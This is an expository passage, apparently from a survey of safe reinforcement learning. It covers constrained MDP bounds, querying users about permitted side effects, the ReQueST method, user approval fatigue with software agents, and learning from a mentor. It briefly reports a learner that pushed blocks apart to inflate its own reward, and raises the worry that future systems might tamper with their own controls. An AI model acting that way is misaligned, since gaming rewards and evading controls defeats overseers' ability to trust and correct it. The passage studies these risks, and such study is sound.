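Some results count the episodes needed to find a good final policy instead of following every episode. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) allows that policy to fall short of the best reward by up to $\varepsilon$ and to exceed each limit by up to $\varepsilon$. In the simpler of the paper's two settings, the learner can sample any action in any state, and the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. With the hospital robot's dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$, going from one limit to 100 increases that number by about 27%.

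The increase is so small because the same samples are used for every constraint. But someone has to specify what the learner measures, so the result doesn't make unlisted hazards any easier to find. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also acknowledge that some states may be too dangerous to sample often, and give a second algorithm that learns by acting in the environment.

The tolerance matters more than the number of constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives bounds for a learner that has to gather its data by acting, with one constraint. If the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a number of episodes of order

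$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which matches the known lower bound for the same problem with no constraint at all. If the final policy has to meet the limit exactly, the number is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

The second figure is larger by a factor of $(H/\rho)^2$, or 6.25 for the hospital robot. If the quietest round had a cost of 4.5 instead of 1, the factor would be 400. The factor arises because the learner has to aim below the limit by the size of its estimation error to be sure of meeting it, and each unit of that margin can reduce the reward by $H/\rho$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the learner must reduce the error to about $\varepsilon\rho/H$, and reducing an error by a given factor requires multiplying the amount of data by the square of that factor.

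Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the limit protects. The difference between a disturbance of 5.1 and one of 5 hardly matters, but the difference between a dose just above a toxic threshold and one just below it may. Both bounds apply only to the final policy. The same paper also bounds violations during learning, but as a sum in which episodes below the limit offset those above it.

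### When nobody supplies a safe policy

If the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, the robot can estimate it first, as in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It stops once the policy's estimated slack is at least three times the statistical error. For the hospital robot over a million rounds, with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on this phase is about 1,600 rounds if the policy's margin is 3 and about 58,000 if it is 0.5.

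If the designer has no safe policy, the robot must find one by trial. The same paper uses two opposing learning algorithms. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while the other shifts the weight towards whichever limit the robot is doing worst on. Once the robot has built up enough slack under every limit, it forms a baseline by picking at random among the policies it has tried. From then on, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe.

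The total violation is at most $H$ times the length of the search, however long the robot operates afterwards. The paper calls this constant violation, but the constant can be large. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the bound on the search length is $H^4S^2A/\rho^2$, or about a million rounds for the hospital robot. According to Zuo and Stradi's comparison, a 2025 algorithm for the same situation has a bound that grows as $1/\rho^4$.

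These are upper bounds, but without a safe baseline some violation is unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and there are two actions, one with a mean cost of $0.5-\rho$ and the other $0.5+3\rho$, and the robot isn't told which is which. Whatever probabilities it chooses, its violations in the two possible worlds add up to at least $2\rho$ per episode. With noisy readings, telling the two worlds apart takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\rho^2$. So in at least one world, the total violation is at least proportional to $1/\rho$, whatever algorithm the robot uses. A safe baseline avoids this violation entirely, so it is worth looking for one even if it performs badly.

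### When the limit itself is uncertain

The hospital might not know how much disturbance its patients can tolerate. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider an agent that gets a noisy reading of the limit along with each reward and cost. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the readings from the most recent episodes, using a fixed fraction of all episodes so far. This window grows as the run continues, so the estimate keeps improving, but old readings lose influence sooner than they would in an average over every episode.

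SPOT then uses either the cautious or the permissive end of the error bar. If the limit is probably between 4 and 6, the cautious version aims for 4 and the permissive version for 6. In both versions, regret and violation grow as $\sqrt{K}$, the same rate as in comparable methods with known limits. Zuo and He let nights under the limit offset nights over it when they total the violations, so even the cautious version may break the limit on many nights. They suggest blending the two ends of the error bar, but analyse only the ends themselves.

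The method learns slowly because a limit on a total can lie anywhere between 0 and $H$. With the hospital robot's dimensions, the error bar is still 8.7 wide on each side after 100 visits, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 30,000 visits. The analysis of the cautious version assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the cautious limit. Early in learning, no policy can, because the cautious limit is 5 minus 8.7, which is negative, and the disturbance to patients in a round can't be negative. Zuo and He have changing conditions in mind, such as a car entering a country with different traffic laws, but their theorem on the estimates measures error against a fixed average limit, so it doesn't cover a limit that keeps changing.

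An uncertain limit would also leave a baseline with less margin. If the limit is known only to be between 4.7 and 5.3, a cautious robot has to plan for 4.7, so a baseline that costs 4.5 has a margin of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The mixing rule would then allow the candidate with a possible cost of 8 on about one night in 18 instead of one in seven.

The table compares the algorithms, leaving out logarithms and factors other than the number of episodes and the margins. For C-UCRL, $T$ counts steps.

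| Algorithm | What the learner starts with | Regret | Total violation | Can violations cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL (2020) | The transitions and a safe baseline | $T^{3/4}$ | None | No |
| OptCMDP (2020) | No safe baseline | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | No |
| OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE+ (2024) | A safe baseline and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/m + 1/m^2$ | None | No |
| CPD-PO, the penalty method of 2024 | The Slater margin | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | No |
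| SPOT (2025) | Noisy readings of the limit | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Yes |
| MA-OPS (2026) | A safe baseline and a bound on its cost | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(m\rho)$ | None | No |

### Harms that cannot be averaged

Disturbance suits this theory well because it happens every night, each instance is minor, and the robot can measure it. Suppose the hospital also worries that the robot might knock over a patient's drip stand and sets a limit of 0.001 accidents per round.

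This limit is a reasonable statement of what the hospital will accept, since no hospital can use robots and reduce the chance of an accident to zero. But a policy exactly at the limit causes an average of ten accidents in 10,000 rounds, and none of the measures in the table records a violation. Counting only positive parts doesn't change this, because each night's figure is already an average over what might happen. A limit on each step, which *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also covers, is still a limit on an average.

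Learning makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot has a baseline that never causes accidents, and it is considering a shortcut. It doesn't know that taking the shortcut knocks over a drip stand every time. Before the robot has any data, the pessimistic cost of the shortcut is 1, so the mixing rule allows it on one night in 1,000. Over 10,000 nights, the robot causes about ten accidents, even though its expected cost never exceeds the limit.

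It might not even have learned to avoid the shortcut by then. S-OPS proposes candidates by their optimistic cost. If an action causes an accident on every trial, the error bars above keep its optimistic cost at zero until the nineteenth accident. Error bars designed for rare events would rule the action out much sooner, but not before the first accident.

A stricter limit prevents most of the accidents by stopping most of the attempts the robot would learn from. With a limit of one accident per million rounds, the robot can try the shortcut only once in a million nights, whether or not it is dangerous. Since costs can't be negative, neither margin can exceed the limit, so the term $1/(m\rho)$ in the bound for MA-OPS is at least $10^{12}$, far more than the number of rounds any robot will make. A nurse who had seen where the drip stand was could have ruled out the shortcut before the first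 night.

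## Which unknown constraints are worth asking about?

A hospital robot that asked a nurse about every object near its route would soon annoy her, and most of her answers wouldn't change the route. A query (a question to a person about whether something is allowed or what to do) is worth her time only if at least one possible answer would change the plan.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea to questions about reward. Their planner knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here means the loss on a single choice of policy, not a total over many episodes:

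$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \big(V_r^{\pi'} - V_r^{\pi}\big).$$

$\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that fits the answers so far. We can imagine an adversary who sees the planner's policy $\pi$ and then picks the reward function $r$ from $\mathcal{R}$ and the rival policy $\pi'$ that make $\pi$ look worst.

Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?", with $b$ halfway between the reward's known bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which gap to halve. The first chooses the widest gap. The second multiplies each gap by how often the planner's policy, or the adversary's, takes that action in that state, and chooses the largest product.

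A planner can act well while leaving most of its uncertainty unresolved. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second way found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with the gaps still at 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the widest gap reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, Regan and Boutilier reduced regret to nearly zero after asking about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

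That planner can also act before it has finished asking, because a wrong guess about reward only reduces the reward it gets, whereas one about a permission breaks a rule.

### A switch, a carpet and some boxes

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses regret to choose the question but not to decide whether to take a risk. In its example, a robot starts in the corner of a building and has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through door d1, which is open, and then door d2, which is closed. On these routes, the robot can push box b1 aside, push box b2 aside, or walk round all the boxes. The building also has a third box, b3, and a third door, d3.

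The robot knows how its actions work, but it doesn't know which side effects, meaning changes that the task didn't ask for, its user would mind. It sorts the features of the building into three groups:

- Free features, such as its own position, which it knows it may change.
- Locked features, which it knows it must leave alone.
- Unknown features, here the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the user says it is free. In the linear program for planning, the occupancy measure must therefore be zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If the user's answers are right and the list of features is complete, the robot can't cause an unwanted side effect even if it chooses its questions badly, though it may end up with a slower route.

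To see how it chooses them, suppose the routes have the following values, and that a long detour disturbs nothing.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Push b1 aside | b1, d2 | 8 |
| Push b2 aside | b2, d2 | 7 |
| Walk round the boxes | d2 | 5 |
| Long detour | None | 0 |

Each of these routes is best under some set of answers. Zhang and colleagues call such policies dominating policies, and they call a feature relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The carpet, b1, b2 and d2 are relevant. Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant, and the robot doesn't need to ask about them, because it would leave them alone whatever the user said about any feature.

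A robot could find the dominating policies by solving the planning problem for every possible set of answers, but $n$ unknown features have $2^n$ sets. The algorithm DomPolicies builds the list of relevant features as it goes:

1. Treat every unknown feature as free and find the best policy. It crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. Lock the carpet and solve again. The best policy now pushes b1 aside and opens d2, so both go on the list.
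3. Lock other combinations of listed features, smallest first, and add any new features that the solutions change.
4. Stop when no combination of listed features remains.

The algorithm can skip many combinations of locked features. If the best policy with some features locked doesn't change b2, then locking b2 as well can't change the answer. All eight combinations that leave the carpet free have the same solution, so the robot solves only one of them. Locking the carpet and d2 leaves only the detour, so the robot can skip every larger combination that includes both. It solves five of the 16 planning problems. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature still doubles the work, but an irrelevant one does not.

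### One question about k features

The robot could ask about all four relevant features, but Zhang and colleagues mostly study a robot that may interrupt its user only once, with a question about at most $k$ features. Let $Q$ be the features it asks about and $C$ the features that are really free. After the answer, it may change only the unknown features that are in both sets, so the best it can do is

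$$u(Q,C) = \max\{V(\pi) : \pi \text{ changes no unknown feature outside } Q \cap C\}.$$

The maximum regret of a question is the most that the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question $Q'$ of the same size:

$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\ \big[u(Q',C) - u(Q,C)\big].$$

The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. With $k=2$ and the values above, the choice looks like this:

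| Features in the question | Worst case for this question | Best value with another question | Value with this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | b1 and d2 are free, the carpet is locked | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and b1, or carpet and b2 | b1 and d2 are free, the carpet is locked | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Any two of b1, b2 and d2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and d2. Asking about b1 and d2 could open a route worth 8, but if only the carpet is free, the robot has to take the detour when it could have taken a route worth 10. Asking about the carpet and b1 is also worse, because permission to move b1 is useless without permission to open d2.

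With many relevant features, even the number of possible questions is large, so the algorithm MMRQ-$k$ prunes them. Suppose it begins by evaluating a question about the carpet and d2. The worst case for that question involves the route through b1, so the algorithm adds b1 to its candidates and evaluates the other pairs from the carpet, d2 and b1. Their worst cases involve no further features, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm can then stop, so it never has to consider b2.

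The other rule uses questions already evaluated to rule out new ones. Once the algorithm finds that asking about b1 and d2 can lose 10 because the carpet may be free, it can skip every other question that leaves out the carpet, since each could lose at least as much.

A greedy method is faster but can miss the best question. In slides on the method, Zhang and colleagues compare two questions whose maximum regrets are 10 and 1. The figures fit a robot that can cross carpets c1 and c2 at no cost, cross c1 alone at a cost of 1, cross c3 alone at a cost of 10, or go around all the carpets at a cost of 20. The greedy method asks about c1 and c2 because crossing both is the best route. If both are locked and c3 is free, the robot goes around at a cost of 20 when it could have crossed c3 at a cost of 10. Asking about c1 and c3 loses at most 1, because if the robot may cross c1, crossing c2 as well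 would save only 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a 6 by 6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. Walking on a carpet carried no penalty, and walking on any other square carried a penalty between 0 and 1. They kept the left column and the top row clear of carpets, so the robot always had one safe route. They scaled the results so that the best question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1.

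MMRQ-$k$ found a question as good as the one from exhaustive search in every case, in less time. The greedy method also did well for small $k$, and when $k$ was close to the number of carpets, almost any question was good enough. The gap between the methods was widest when ten carpets were relevant and each question covered four of them, which gives 210 possible questions.

Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so the cautious question can be a poor one. Suppose that in the example there is a 1% chance that the carpet is free and a 90% chance for everything else, because users almost never let robots onto the carpet but nearly always let them move boxes and open doors. The cautious question, about the carpet and d2, is then worth about 4.6 on average, while asking about b1 and d2 is worth about 6.9. Zhang and colleagues also ran their algorithm with expected regret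 and a model of the user's answers. It beat the greedy method except where permission was very unlikely or nearly certain, where the choice of method made little difference.

### When the robot knows no safe policy

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) removes the detour the robot could fall back on, along with the way round the boxes. Now every route to the switch changes something the robot has no permission to change. The policy must also reach the goal, so the robot can't stand still. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for a whole route or knows that no permitted route exists, in which case it tells the user. It knows the probability that each feature is free to change and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

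Their smallest example has four unknown features, A, B, C and D. One route changes A and B, the other changes A and C, and neither changes D. A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C are each free with probability 0.6.

An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask about its most promising feature, which here means B or C. Suppose the robot starts with B. If B is free, it needs one more answer, about A, which settles the matter either way. If B is locked, it asks about C, and if C is free, it still has to ask about A. The expected number of questions is

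$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2) = 2.24.$$

Starting with A is better because both routes need it. Half the time A is locked, and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about B, and about C only if B is locked:

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.$$

Zhang and colleagues use a concept from linear programming, the irreducible infeasible set, to find such an order without comparing every possible one. This is a set of features that blocks every route if all of them are locked and everything else is free, but not if any one of them is also free. In this example the sets are {A} and {B, C}. In the room, they are {carpet, d2} and {carpet, b1, b2}.

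The robot has found a safe policy when it knows of at least one free feature in every blocking set, and it has proved that none exists when it knows of at least one locked feature on every route. Each of these is a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to pick a few items that between them hit every set in a collection. The robot doesn't know in advance which of the two it will be able to finish, so it scores each feature by its expected progress on both. If $p$ is the probability that a feature is free, the score is

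$$h = p \times (\text{share of blocking sets that contain it}) + (1-p) \times (\text{share of routes that contain it}).$$

After each answer, the robot removes the sets and routes it settles and recomputes the scores. At the start, A scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and B and C each score $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$. D isn't in any set or on any route, so the robot never asks about it.

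This score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose A is free with probability 0.9, and B and C with probability 0.1 each. A still has the highest score, but the chance that a safe route exists is only about 17%. The quickest way to prove that there is no safe route is usually to learn that B and C are both locked.

| Probability of being free | A, then B, then C if needed | B, then C if B is locked, then A if needed |
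|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B and C 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.24 |
| A 0.9, B and C 0.1 | 2.71 | 2.09 |

A second heuristic handles both cases. For each possible answer, it estimates how many more questions the robot would need to ask, accounting for the probability that a safe policy exists. It takes more computing time than the simple score.

On 6 by 6 grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked nearly as few questions with either heuristic as with the optimal order, and the second heuristic came closer. Computing the optimal order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either heuristic took. Simpler rules did well only when permission was generally likely or generally unlikely. The results followed the same pattern on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had five seconds to list routes and blocking sets, so its lists were incomplete.

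The blocking sets should be all the minimal sets that share at least one feature with each route, but the 2020 paper uses the sets that share exactly one. The two definitions agree in both examples above, but not in general. Suppose one route changes features A and B, another changes B and C, and a third changes A and C. Locking any two of the features blocks every route, so there are three blocking sets, but no set shares exactly one feature with each route. The paper's formula would therefore find no blocking sets, and the robot would conclude before asking anything that it had a safe policy. It would then try to solve the linear program for that policy and find no solution, so the error would leave it stuck but wouldn't make it break a rule.

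### Asking about imagined behaviour

Zhang's robot needs a list of features to ask about, but the ReQueST method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does not need one. A person judges examples of behaviour that the agent has generated but not carried out, so the agent can learn about an unsafe state without entering it.

The agent starts with a model of how its actions change the world, such as one learned from a person's safe driving. It uses the model to generate imagined behaviour, and the person gives each step a reward. A neural network learns to predict these rewards. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, and it plans with both models.

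The agent doesn't generate examples at random. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe four kinds, each of which gives the person something different to correct:

- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there will be most informative.
- Behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may exploit a mistake in the reward model.
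- Behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which shows where the unsafe states are.
- Behaviour unlike anything so far.

ReQueST was tested with simulated users. In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal from one corner of a plane and then had to reach it from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learn only from visited states found the goal quickly but never discovered the trap. ReQueST generated hypothetical states in and around the trap, and with enough labels its agent stopped falling in, though it reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of attempts. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's agent also drove better than agents trained with the earlier methods.

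People are slower and less reliable than simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeated the exercise with paid contractors and a three-dimensional arena, where an agent had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model of its dynamics. Labelling took only 10 hours. The contractors watched short clips and drew a curve showing the reward at each moment, with negative values near the edge.

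A standard reinforcement learner fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the standard learner ate all three.

In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal, and touching the blocks was unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart to give itself a high reward and barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agents could do it, but they still hit the blocks fairly often in small arenas.

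Rahtz and colleagues also removed every unsafe run from the data, so the dynamics model was trained without any examples of falls. The agent was about as safe as before. This result is encouraging for a method meant to avoid real accidents, but it may depend on the arena having a visible edge, which contractors could mark as dangerous before the agent reached it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no such warning zone, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens.

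The agent's performance depended heavily on how much information each answer contained. When contractors gave only three labels (good, neutral and unsafe), the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained very little information about the task. A single yes or no is more useful in Zhang's room because the planner starts with exact information about what each permission would allow.

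### Answers that are linked or wrong

Both of Zhang's papers assume that features are independent, so the answer about one box doesn't help predict the answer about another. But real permissions are often correlated. If B and C in the four-feature example are two carpets in the same room and always have the same answer, the robot never needs to ask about both, and the average number of questions falls from 1.7 to 1.5. A planner that wrongly assumes independence would also estimate the chance of finding a safe route at 42%, when it is 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features with linked answers and asking about one from each group, but this is safe only if the link is certain.

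A permission can also come with conditions. The user may not mind the robot opening door d2 as long as it closes the door afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the robot using the greedy method asked whether d2 was locked and whether it had to be closed again. With MMRQ-$k$, the robot asked about d2 and the carpet. Whether the robot could use the carpet mattered more, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

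Wrong answers are more serious, because the method's safety depends on the answers being correct. Suppose a user answers incorrectly for 5% of features. If the user says that A and B are free, there is still about an 8% chance that at least one is locked. A route that relies on ten such answers, each as doubtful as the one about A, would have about a 40% chance of breaking a rule.

Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on software assistants that remember their users' preferences, assumes that asking carries a fixed penalty $\kappa$ and that the answer is wrong with probability $\zeta$. If the assistant simply acts on the answer, it should ask whenever its chance of being wrong without asking is greater than $\kappa + \zeta$. With both at 0.05, it should ask when it is less than 90% sure. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable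 for preferences but makes the assistant ask too rarely about hazards. In the earlier two-route example, a question became more valuable as the penalty for a violation rose. *CAPTURE* also states that its theorem is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

### Tired users and confusing questions

Recent evidence on how people answer comes mostly from software agents built on language models, which run commands, edit files and make bookings for their users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. (Some reports involved both.)

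Letting people set rules in advance may not reduce the number of prompts much. In the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decisions. When the agent did ask, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that how carefully people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, as well as on time pressure and fatigue.

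The number of questions affects safety as well as the user's comfort. Zhang's rule treats an explicit yes as proof that a feature is free, but a yes from someone who has stopped reading the questions is weak evidence. A planner that asks two well-chosen questions may therefore be safer than one that asks twenty, even if the second collects more permissions.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce interruptions. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, much as Zhang's robot asks before it moves. Others offer an "always allow" option, which saves effort but gradually widens what the agent may do without the user noticing. A third approach is to screen actions by risk and ask only about the dangerous ones. This is meant to be both secure and easy on the user, but the paper found no product that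 does it.

Agents can also ask too little. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with missing details, finds that agents are less likely to comply with constraints when they are unclear, and seldom ask about them. It advises users to state up front which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. That is sensible, but it relies on the user, who may not know which details will matter. In Zhang's room, for example, a conscientious user would have mentioned b3 and d3.

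Two other proposals narrow down what the agent has to ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) looks at the assumptions behind an action. If a user says "cancel my reservation", the agent assumes that there is only one. It may go ahead if a complete search shows just one, if the user says which one to cancel, or if it tells the user about any other reservation while the cancellation can still be undone. Zhang's robot can only ask the user. Searching first would save questions when the environment holds the answer, but a search can't show what the user would mind. Telling the user afterwards helps only if the action can be undone, so it wouldn't work for a broken vase.

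*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) distinguishes missing information from missing permission. An agent that needs to know why a customer wants to cancel asks for the reason, but the reason doesn't count as permission to cancel. To get permission, the agent shows the customer the exact action and its consequences. Each approval covers one use of that action, and if anything about the action changes, the agent has to ask again. This is stricter than Zhang's rule, where a feature stays free after a single yes, and it guards against using an old permission for a new action. It also requires more questions, which brings back the problem of tired users.

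None of this helps if the user doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user knows what each feature means, which is reasonable for carpets and boxes but less so for computer commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt asking to run a short setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would list the files the command will change, although the agent may not be able to predict them.

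ReQueST makes some questions easier to answer by showing people behaviour instead of naming a feature. A person who couldn't define a safe distance from the edge can still see that the agent is about to fall. But Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on people recognising danger, and that future systems might interfere with their own controls in ways nobody could spot in a video. The contractors also found the task extremely monotonous, and some reported mild motion sickness. In some tasks, a person may find it easier to take over and show the agent what to do than to answer questions about what it may change.

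## When can a mentor replace trial and error?

A mentor is a person or system that, when queried, shows the action it would take in the current state. A nurse can act as the hospital robot's mentor by briefly taking the controls, and she doesn't have to name the hazard or list what the robot may change. The robot then knows one acceptable action for that state without having tried any. But a robot that handed over control at every step would be useless, so the practical question is how quickly it can stop asking without becoming dangerous.

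*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a hard version of this problem, in which the mentor is the agent's only source of feedback. The agent learns nothing about danger from its own actions. For example, a robot that gets past a drip stand without touching it can't tell whether the risk of hitting it was one in a million or one in three.

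In each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ that describes its situation. It then either picks an action $y_t$ or hands over to the mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret is

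$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step tends to zero, which is too weak here. An agent that adds a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at every step meets that standard. In a run of 10,000 steps, the added risk is 1% per step, and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret $R_T$ to tend to zero as $T$ grows. The agent can meet this requirement because it knows $T$ in advance and can be more careful from the first step when the run is longer.

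A low regret means little if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor who runs a 0.1% risk at each step has about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, so even the most reckless agent has a regret of at most 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Local generalisation

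The agent may never see exactly the same input twice, so it needs some way to reuse the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big) - \mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Both payoffs are for situation $x$. The first is for the mentor's action in $x$, and the second is for doing in $x$ what the mentor would do in $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ are close, the second payoff is not much lower than the first.

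Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on X-rays, which probably carry similar cancer risks if their density and location are alike. Suppose $L$ is 0.02 per millimetre and a doctor has decided what to do about the smaller spot. If an AI system does the same for the larger spot, it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. If the risk rose abruptly at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better description of the spots would place them far apart.

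The assumption resembles SafeOpt's limit on slope. If the safety of every action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the mentor always picks the safest action, then local generalisation holds with constant $2L$. But SafeOpt measures how safe each setting is, while this agent sees only which action the mentor took.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

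### A worst case for agents that ask less and less

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly fails even though the mentor never does. This is true even if the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

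The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but falls to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other. In sections where the agent hasn't asked, it can only guess, and on average half its guesses are wrong.

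The number of sections can't be too large or too small. With as many sections as steps, the wrong action is so nearly safe that an agent with $L = 1$ would survive with probability at least $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%, even if it were wrong every time. With very few sections, the agent could ask the mentor in every one. The proof sets the number of sections to roughly the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps.

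For a million steps and 1,000 questions, that is about 31,600 sections, and the agent asks no questions in at least 30,600 of them. It takes about 484,000 wrong actions. With $L = 1$, each has a risk of at most 0.0016%, and half that on average, but together they leave the agent with only about a 2% chance of survival. With 100 million steps and 10,000 questions, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

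This is a worst case, and few real mentors resemble it. The right action changes at random thousands of times across the range, and the number of changes grows as the run gets longer. A nurse steering round equipment follows much more regular patterns, and the positive result relies on such patterns.

### Mentors whose policies can be learned

Suppose the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Whether it can learn which policy the mentor follows depends on how varied the class is, and there are two standard measures of that variety.

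The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every combination of two actions. For example, the class of all rules of the form "slow down if the corridor is narrower than $c$" has VC dimension 1. For a single corridor, some rules slow down and others don't, but for two corridors of different widths, no rule slows down only in the wider one.

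The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary chooses each input after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, but its answers must fit at least one policy in the class. If $c$ has 1,024 possible values, the adversary can keep presenting a width in the middle of the remaining range and declaring the learner's guess wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so the adversary can force ten mistakes. If $c$ can be any real number, the halving never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

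Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result for inputs chosen by an adversary if the Littlestone dimension is finite, and for smooth inputs if only the VC dimension is finite. Inputs are smooth when no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a region that fills 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the probability, so the adversary can't place inputs precisely enough to keep halving the range.

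For two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give them all equal weight.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently, and select one that made the fewest errors on this input. Otherwise select a policy at random, in proportion to the weights.
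3. See which action the selected policy proposes, and find the nearest stored input where the mentor took that action. If it is more than a distance $r$ away, or there isn't one, hand over to the mentor and store the input with the answer.
4. Otherwise take the proposed action.

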